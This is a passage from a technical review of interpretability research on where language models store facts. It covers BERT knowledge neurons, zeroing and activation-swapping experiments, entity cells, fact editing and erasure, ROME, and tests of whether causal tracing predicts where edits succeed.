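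In their appendix, Niu and colleagues listed one BERT neuron for the singular and one for the plural when the blank was the determiner. When the blank was the noun, as in "that grocery store", they listed more than 20 for each. The grammatical relation is the same in both cases, but there are only four determiners and many nouns. They didn't explain the difference, but we'd expect it if many of the neurons are specific to particular words or kinds of word.

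### Zeroing compared with swapping

Zeroing neurons can also make the right answer more likely. *Darkness Visible*, the study that found "routing neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, also zeroed the 20 neurons with the highest attribution scores for each of 20 factual prompts. The probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, increasing on 17 prompts, barely changing on two and falling on one. The proposed explanation is that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", so removing them exposes an answer that attention has already supplied.

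The result is puzzling, because a positive exact score means that zeroing the neuron alone makes the answer less likely. Zeroing twenty such neurons together could make it more likely only if they interact strongly. Alternatively, the ranking may have ignored the sign of the scores and so included neurons that make the answer less likely. The test covered one layer and didn't filter the neurons across paraphrases, so it is not a full replication of Dai and colleagues' method. *Darkness Visible* leaves open whether the same holds for BERT, which also uses the text after the blank and so should be less likely to predict "the".

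Another problem with zeroing is that it can affect questions the neurons weren't chosen for. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a study of small language models, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm", and chose 12 neurons per question, mainly for the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's margin, the right option's score minus the other's, by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the chosen neurons on ten new questions still reduced the margin by 24 percent.

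When Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed, even though by the usual standards the neurons seem to matter for knowledge of capitals. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. If a neuron's activation is the same for France and Sweden, it adds the same vector in both cases, so it can't be what makes the model choose Paris for one and Stockholm for the other. Zeroing the neurons had removed a constant signal that the model relied on for any question of this form.

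Swapping is informative because the replacement is a normal value for the neuron, and the researcher can choose what differs between the two prompts. Take the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___" and three hypothetical neurons that favour "Dublin":

| Neuron responds to | Set to zero | Value from "The capital of France is ___" | Value from "The language of Ireland is ___" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any question about a capital | "Dublin" less likely | No change | "Dublin" less likely |
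| Anything about Ireland | "Dublin" less likely | "Dublin" less likely | No change |
| Ireland's capital only | "Dublin" less likely | "Dublin" less likely | "Dublin" less likely |

Zeroing gives the same result for all three neurons, but the two swaps together identify the one specific to the fact. Even that neuron might not store the fact. If earlier layers had already found "Dublin", a later neuron that only passed the word on would behave the same way.

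Yavuz studied neurons in a different model from BERT, and the search did not average attribution scores along a path or require agreement across paraphrases. BERT's knowledge neurons can't all be constant, since their activations differed sharply between kinds of web text. But they could be nearly constant across prompts about different capitals, and Dai and colleagues' experiment would not have shown it. *Darkness Visible* reports a very small swap test, in which copying the activations of the top 20 neurons from one country's prompt to another's did not transfer the capital in any of the five cases.

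Swapping activations can change an answer when the neurons do carry something specific. Yavuz also studied two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the intermediate step, here "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the answer begin with the intermediate name in 26 of 32 cases. Random neurons never had this effect, and the selected neurons had much less effect on other two-step questions.

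Part of the effect came from disruption, because activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the right answer's lead. The neurons also weren't always unique, since in 17 of the 28 cases where the full group made the model prefer the intermediate name, two smaller groups with no neurons in common could each do the same.

### Neurons for entities

The best evidence that single neurons can carry specific content is about entities (people, places and other named things), not facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", named after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person. Mor Geva, a co-author, had led the work on FFNs as key-value memories.

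For each of 200 well-known entities, they gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They measured every neuron's activation at the last token of the name and picked the neuron whose activation was most consistently strong. They didn't choose neurons by their effect on the answer, so the method avoids the circularity of Dai and colleagues' test. For 99 percent of the entities, the neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and the name "Paris" led to the same Paris neuron in several languages.

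To suppress a cell, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a negative number, as low as −3. When they suppressed Obama's cell, their measure of how well the model recalled facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test for this kind of selective loss. The test doesn't show that the model needs the cell, because multiplying by −3 reverses and triples the cell's contribution instead of just removing it, which can push the model away from the entity.

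Activating the cells is a stronger test than zeroing them. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and at that position inserted an average of the model's internal vectors for entities. They then set one cell to a value based on its activation for the missing entity. On the 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, activating the right cell recovered 63.3 percent of the answers. Activating another entity's cell recovered 1.8 percent, and so did using the average vector alone. Since the question no longer contained the name, the right cell must have supplied information about which entity was meant. Zeroing a cell can't show this, because a model may fail without a neuron for many reasons.

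The 63.3 percent figure is probably somewhat inflated, because Yona and colleagues chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity and counted an answer as recovered if its first token was among the model's top five predictions. Some cells also seem to respond partly to the wording of the name. In their list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy.

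These cells are in early layers and act where the name appears, whereas most of the knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT are in the top layers and act at the blank. A single cell helps retrieve many facts about its entity, so it is more like a neuron for Ireland than a neuron for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital. Yona and colleagues describe the cells as access points to facts that the model stores in a more distributed form.

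The effects were weaker in most of the other models. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression test. In each model outside the Qwen family, 33 to 40 cells passed. Activating those cells worked for 23 of 37 entities in OLMo-7B and 12 of 33 in OpenLLaMA-7B, but for only 5 of 40 in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

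## Rewriting the weights to update or erase facts

Dai and colleagues also changed the weights in the value slots of knowledge neurons, which, unlike zeroing an activation, affects every later run of the model. They did this first to replace individual facts and then to erase whole relations, such as people's places of birth. If these slots store a fact's answer, overwriting them should change the answer and emptying them should remove it.

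### Updating a fact

Suppose the aim is to make BERT name Cork instead of Dublin as the capital of Ireland. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the knowledge neurons for the old fact by attribution.
2. Drop every neuron that 10 percent or more of the relation's facts share, to limit the damage to those facts.
3. From the value slot of each remaining neuron, subtract the embedding of "Dublin", and add eight times the embedding of "Cork".

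An embedding is the vector that represents a word inside the model. If v is a neuron's value slot, t the embedding of the old answer and t′ that of the new one, the edit is

$$v \leftarrow v - t + 8t'$$

For each relation, Dai and colleagues tried this on ten facts that BERT had learned. They replaced each answer with a randomly chosen one of the same type, such as another city, and edited about four neurons per fact. For comparison, they made the same edit to an equal number of random neurons.

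| | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction changed | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| New answer became the top prediction | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Rise in perplexity, same relation | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Rise in perplexity, other relations | 7.2 | 4.3 |

Across 340 facts from 34 relations, the edit changed 165 answers and left 175 unchanged. Of the changed answers, 117 became the intended word and 48 became some other word.

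The side effects are harder to judge. In the erasure experiment, BERT's perplexity on other relations started at roughly 120 to 140, so a rise of 7.2 is about 5 or 6 percent. Within a single relation it started anywhere from 28 to 2,279, so a rise of 8.4 could be serious or negligible. Both measures also average over many unrelated entities, so an edit that made BERT answer "Cork" to every question about Ireland would hardly affect them. The filter in the second step wouldn't prevent such an edit, since a neuron for Ireland is relevant to only a few facts about capitals.

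### Why a successful update doesn't locate the old fact

When the preprint appeared, Christiano objected to the inference that a neuron stores a fact because editing the neuron changes the fact. He argued that adding the difference between two word embeddings to a model's internal vector, at any layer, should make one word more likely and the other less likely. Writing that difference into the value slot of any active neuron should therefore have at least roughly the same effect, whatever the slot contained before.

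Editing one neuron changes the output by its activation times (8t′ − t), where t and t′ are the embeddings of the old and new answers. If four edited neurons each have an activation of 1, the total change is 32t′ − 4t, regardless of what their slots held before. BERT scores candidate words using the same embeddings, so this change pushes it strongly towards the new answer.

This may also explain why editing random neurons failed. GELU turns negative inputs into activations slightly below zero, and many neurons are in that state on any given input. Four neurons with activations of −0.05 would change the output by −1.6t′ + 0.2t, a small push in the wrong direction. Perplexity rose, so some of the random neurons must have been active on some prompts, but nothing made them especially likely to be active on the prompt for the edited fact. The control therefore shows that it helps to edit neurons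 that respond to the prompt, but not that the knowledge neurons held the old answer.

Dai and colleagues could have separated the two explanations using neurons they had already identified. The neurons from their activation baseline are highly active on almost any prompt, so editing them should also make the model give the new answer, though with far more damage elsewhere. Another test would be to subtract the old answer's embedding without adding a new one. If the slots stored "Dublin", this alone should remove much of the support for it. In their edit, the subtraction has only an eighth of the weight of the addition.

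The result supports a claim about keys. The chosen neurons respond selectively enough that writing a new answer into their slots often makes the model give that answer to the intended prompts, with moderate effects on other prompts.

### Erasing a relation

To erase a relation, Dai and colleagues found the knowledge neurons for all its facts, kept the 20 that appeared most often, and set their value slots to zero. A neuron whose value slot is zero adds nothing to the output, however active it is, so this amounts to suppressing the 20 neurons permanently and at every position in the text. They chose four relations that can involve sensitive personal information.

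| Relation | Perplexity on the erased relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450.0 → 2,996.0 (+107%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1%) |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+37%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4%) |
| Occupation | 2,279.0 → 5,202.0 (+128%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4%) |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 (+141%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10%) |

The inverse of perplexity is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens. If the perplexity covers only the missing answer, BERT gave the right citizenship an average probability of about 3.6 percent before the erasure and 2.6 percent after. The average fell from 1.7 to 0.7 percent for work location, and from about 0.07 to about 0.03 percent for place of birth, where BERT had little knowledge to erase.

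This conversion would be wrong if the perplexity covered every word in the prompt. Only the code that produced the figures could confirm whether it did, but the preprint's accuracy figures suggest that the perplexity covered only the answer. Before erasure, BERT answered 43.33 percent of citizenship prompts correctly, 32.40 percent of work location prompts, 2.62 percent of place of birth prompts and 1.09 percent of occupation prompts. The perplexities rank the four relations in the same order. Perplexity over whole sentences would depend mostly on how predictable their wording is, so there would be no reason for it to follow accuracy so closely.

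On this reading, the erasure weakened the relations without removing them. Citizenship answers kept about 73 percent of their average probability, and work locations about 41 percent. If a fact were stored only in its knowledge neurons, which is the strongest reading of the term, the loss should have been much larger, unless the 20 neurons leave out many that belong to individual facts. Even a large loss on one wording would not show that the fact was gone, because Chen and colleagues found in later models that erasing the neurons for one wording often left the answers to paraphrases intact.

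Erasure has a comparatively small effect on other relations, which shows some selectivity. However, the average covers more than 30 relations, so it could hide considerable harm to the few most at risk. For example, the neurons for places of birth may include some that favour city names in general, like neuron 1122 in layer 10, which also appeared for Baku and Dublin. Erasing such neurons could harm answers about places of death.

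### How the preprint differed

The preprint's only evidence for updating facts was three examples. The edits changed BERT's answer for Steve Jobs's employer from Microsoft to Apple, for Haiti's official language from English to French, and for the language of the software CherryPy from English to Python. Each edit subtracted the old answer's embedding once and added the new answer's embedding once.

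For erasure, Dai and colleagues originally selected every neuron that belonged to at least five of a relation's facts, which left 6 to 27 neurons. They overwrote these neurons' slots with the embedding of BERT's marker for unknown words instead of zeros, and measured accuracy on the erased relation instead of perplexity. Accuracy fell from 43.33 to 26.44 percent on citizenship and from 32.40 to 12.80 percent on work location. Perplexity on other relations rose by 2 to 14 percent.

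Christiano suspected that the three updates were hand-picked and that the method was too brittle for a systematic test. He also pointed out that each update replaced a wrong answer with a right one, to which BERT had probably already assigned substantial probability. The final version addresses both points with 340 updates that replace answers BERT had learned with random ones, which is harder. The 34.4 percent success rate shows that the effect was real, but that he was right to doubt its reliability.

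He also worried that writing the unknown-word embedding into the slots might disrupt the model more generally. Zeroing the slots avoids that. His complaint that nobody had tried other neurons is only partly resolved, because random neurons are an easy comparison to beat. He had also asked whether perplexity covered the missing word or the whole prompt, which matters more in the final version because Dai and colleagues used perplexity there for the erased relation as well. The preprint's accuracy figures show more clearly how much survived, since BERT still correctly answered more than half of the citizenship prompts it had originally got right.

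### Later tests of the edits

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, compared this method with newer ways of editing a model and found that it did badly. They measured reliability, the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, the method's reliability was 22.51 percent for the model T5-XL and 11.34 percent for GPT-J. On CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, it was 47.86 percent for T5-XL but only 1.66 percent for GPT-J. Niu and colleagues later cited these figures as evidence against knowledge neurons.

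*Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that knowledge-neuron edits to a 7-billion-parameter Chinese version of LLaMA had reliability scores of 4.63 in English and 3.09 in Chinese. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on the new fact, scored 20.46 and 9.54. The researchers left both methods out of their main comparison.

By 2023 the method was obsolete as a practical editing tool. These failures are weaker evidence about where facts are stored, because an edit in the right place can still fail if it is too weak. The recipe of editing four neurons with a fixed multiple of an embedding came from BERT-base, and a handful of neurons has less influence in a larger model.

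### ROME and edits at the subject

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, proposed a different location for facts and a much more reliable edit. They studied models that read from left to right, mainly GPT-2 XL, and located facts with a method they called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___":

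1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers record its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean vector at one position and layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the FFNs' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that FFNs in the middle layers retrieve information about the subject while the model processes its name, and that attention in higher layers then copies that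 information to the end of the prompt. If they are right, and BERT works similarly, many of the knowledge neurons at the blank act on an answer that the model has already retrieved.

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the whole pattern of activations in a layer as the key, instead of each neuron separately. Let k be the column of activations that the layer's neurons have at the last token of the subject, averaged over several contexts. Let W be the second linear layer, with the value slots as its columns, so that the FFN's output is Wk. An optimisation then searches for an output v that makes the model predict the new answer, while keeping its continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones. The edit is

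$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which activation patterns are common, and the update uses it to keep the change in output small for those patterns.

In a layer with two neurons, where k = (2, 1), C is the identity matrix, and d = v − Wk is the change needed in the output, ROME adds 0.4d to the first value slot and 0.2d to the second. The output for the edited subject then changes by 2 × 0.4d + 1 × 0.2d = d, while the output for a subject with the pattern (0, 1) changes by only 0.2d. Dai and colleagues' edit also adds multiples of one vector to several value slots, but it gives the same weight to a few chosen neurons and builds the vector from word embeddings. ROME weights all the neurons in a layer by their part in the pattern and optimises the vector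 to produce the intended result.

On 10,000 ZsRE facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. Fine-tuning a single layer reached 99.6 percent on the same test, so an edit can succeed on its own prompt without any theory of where facts are stored. Meng and colleagues argued that earlier methods, including knowledge neurons, either failed to carry over to paraphrases or changed unrelated facts, and that ROME avoided both problems.

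### What an edited model fails to infer

An edit that changes a fact should also change what follows from it. Yao and colleagues called this portability and tested for it. For example, after an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should name Boston instead of Dublin as the city where he studied. Niu and colleagues report that editing methods succeeded on about 90 percent of simple paraphrases but only about 50 percent of questions like this one.

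Niu and colleagues added two tests and applied them to ROME in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. The symmetry test reverses a relation. After changing Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in the model, they checked whether it ranked "Canada" above "Italy" as the completion of "Rome is the capital of". The synonym test rewords the answer. After changing Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, they checked whether the model ranked "linguist" above "philosopher" as a description of him.

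| | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability on the edited prompts | 96.4–99.8% | 100% |
| Symmetry | 23.7–25.2% | 33.4–33.6% |
| Synonyms | 52.4% | 58.4% |

They took this as evidence that ROME changes associations between particular words rather than knowledge. The synonym result is a more serious problem for ROME, because the edited subject is still in the prompt and the model only has to express the same claim in different words.

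The symmetry test is less fair. ROME ties the new answer to the activation pattern for Canada, so the edit is unlikely to affect the response to "Rome is the capital of", which doesn't mention Canada. A model that still answers "Italy" also isn't plainly inconsistent, because the edit doesn't imply that Rome has stopped being the capital of Italy. The low scores do show that ROME writes a one-way link from subject to answer, which is narrower than what people usually mean by knowing a fact.

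### Whether a fact's location predicts where to edit it

Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, so ROME's success seemed to support the tracing method. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. They compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well ROME worked there. They scored each edit by the share of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

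At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, the correlation should be positive. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, yet edits within that range changed them successfully. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

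Those percentages partly reflect how well ROME works in almost every layer. Its average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent in every other layer they tested except the last. Scores in the other layers vary so little that much of the variation explained by the choice of layer is probably the difference between the last layer and the rest. Even so, a successful edit in one layer can't show that the fact was stored there, because edits succeed in nearly every layer.

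Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing and amplifying facts. Tracing predicted success best when the edit had to restore the right answer after they added noise to the subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing. Even then, the choice of layer mattered much more than the tracing results.

Hase and colleagues named Dai and colleagues among the researchers who had supported a claim about location by changing the model there and observing the expected effect. This test does not show whether a change elsewhere would have worked as well. Hase and colleagues compared layers, not single neurons, and did not test knowledge neurons directly, but their argument still applies to the updating experiment. If editing success is a poor guide to location, successful knowledge-neuron edits are weak evidence that the facts are in those neurons, and the low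 reliability of the edits is also weak evidence that the facts are elsewhere.

In June 2026, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg offered an explanation in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They looked for the smallest sets of layers that must process an entity's name before the model can answer a question about it, using 2,000 prompts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only some layers process Merkel's name in sequence. At the layers in between, they inserted vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the layers in between to process Merkel's name.

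The sets averaged about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding, and often skipped layers. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a different set that also produced the answer for 80.1 percent of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7 percent in Qwen. These alternative sets were longer, and the answer became available much later, on average around layer 14 in LLaMA instead of layer 5.

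In Hochman and colleagues' account, a model recalls a fact by transforming the entity's vector several times, and an edit works if it changes a transformation the model needs, whether or not the fact is stored there. This fits Hase and colleagues' results, but Hochman and colleagues did not test it by editing the models. The alternative sets can also overlap with the original ones, so they aren't necessarily separate copies of a fact. It is also unclear whether the models normally use the alternative sets, since the experiments forced the computation through them.
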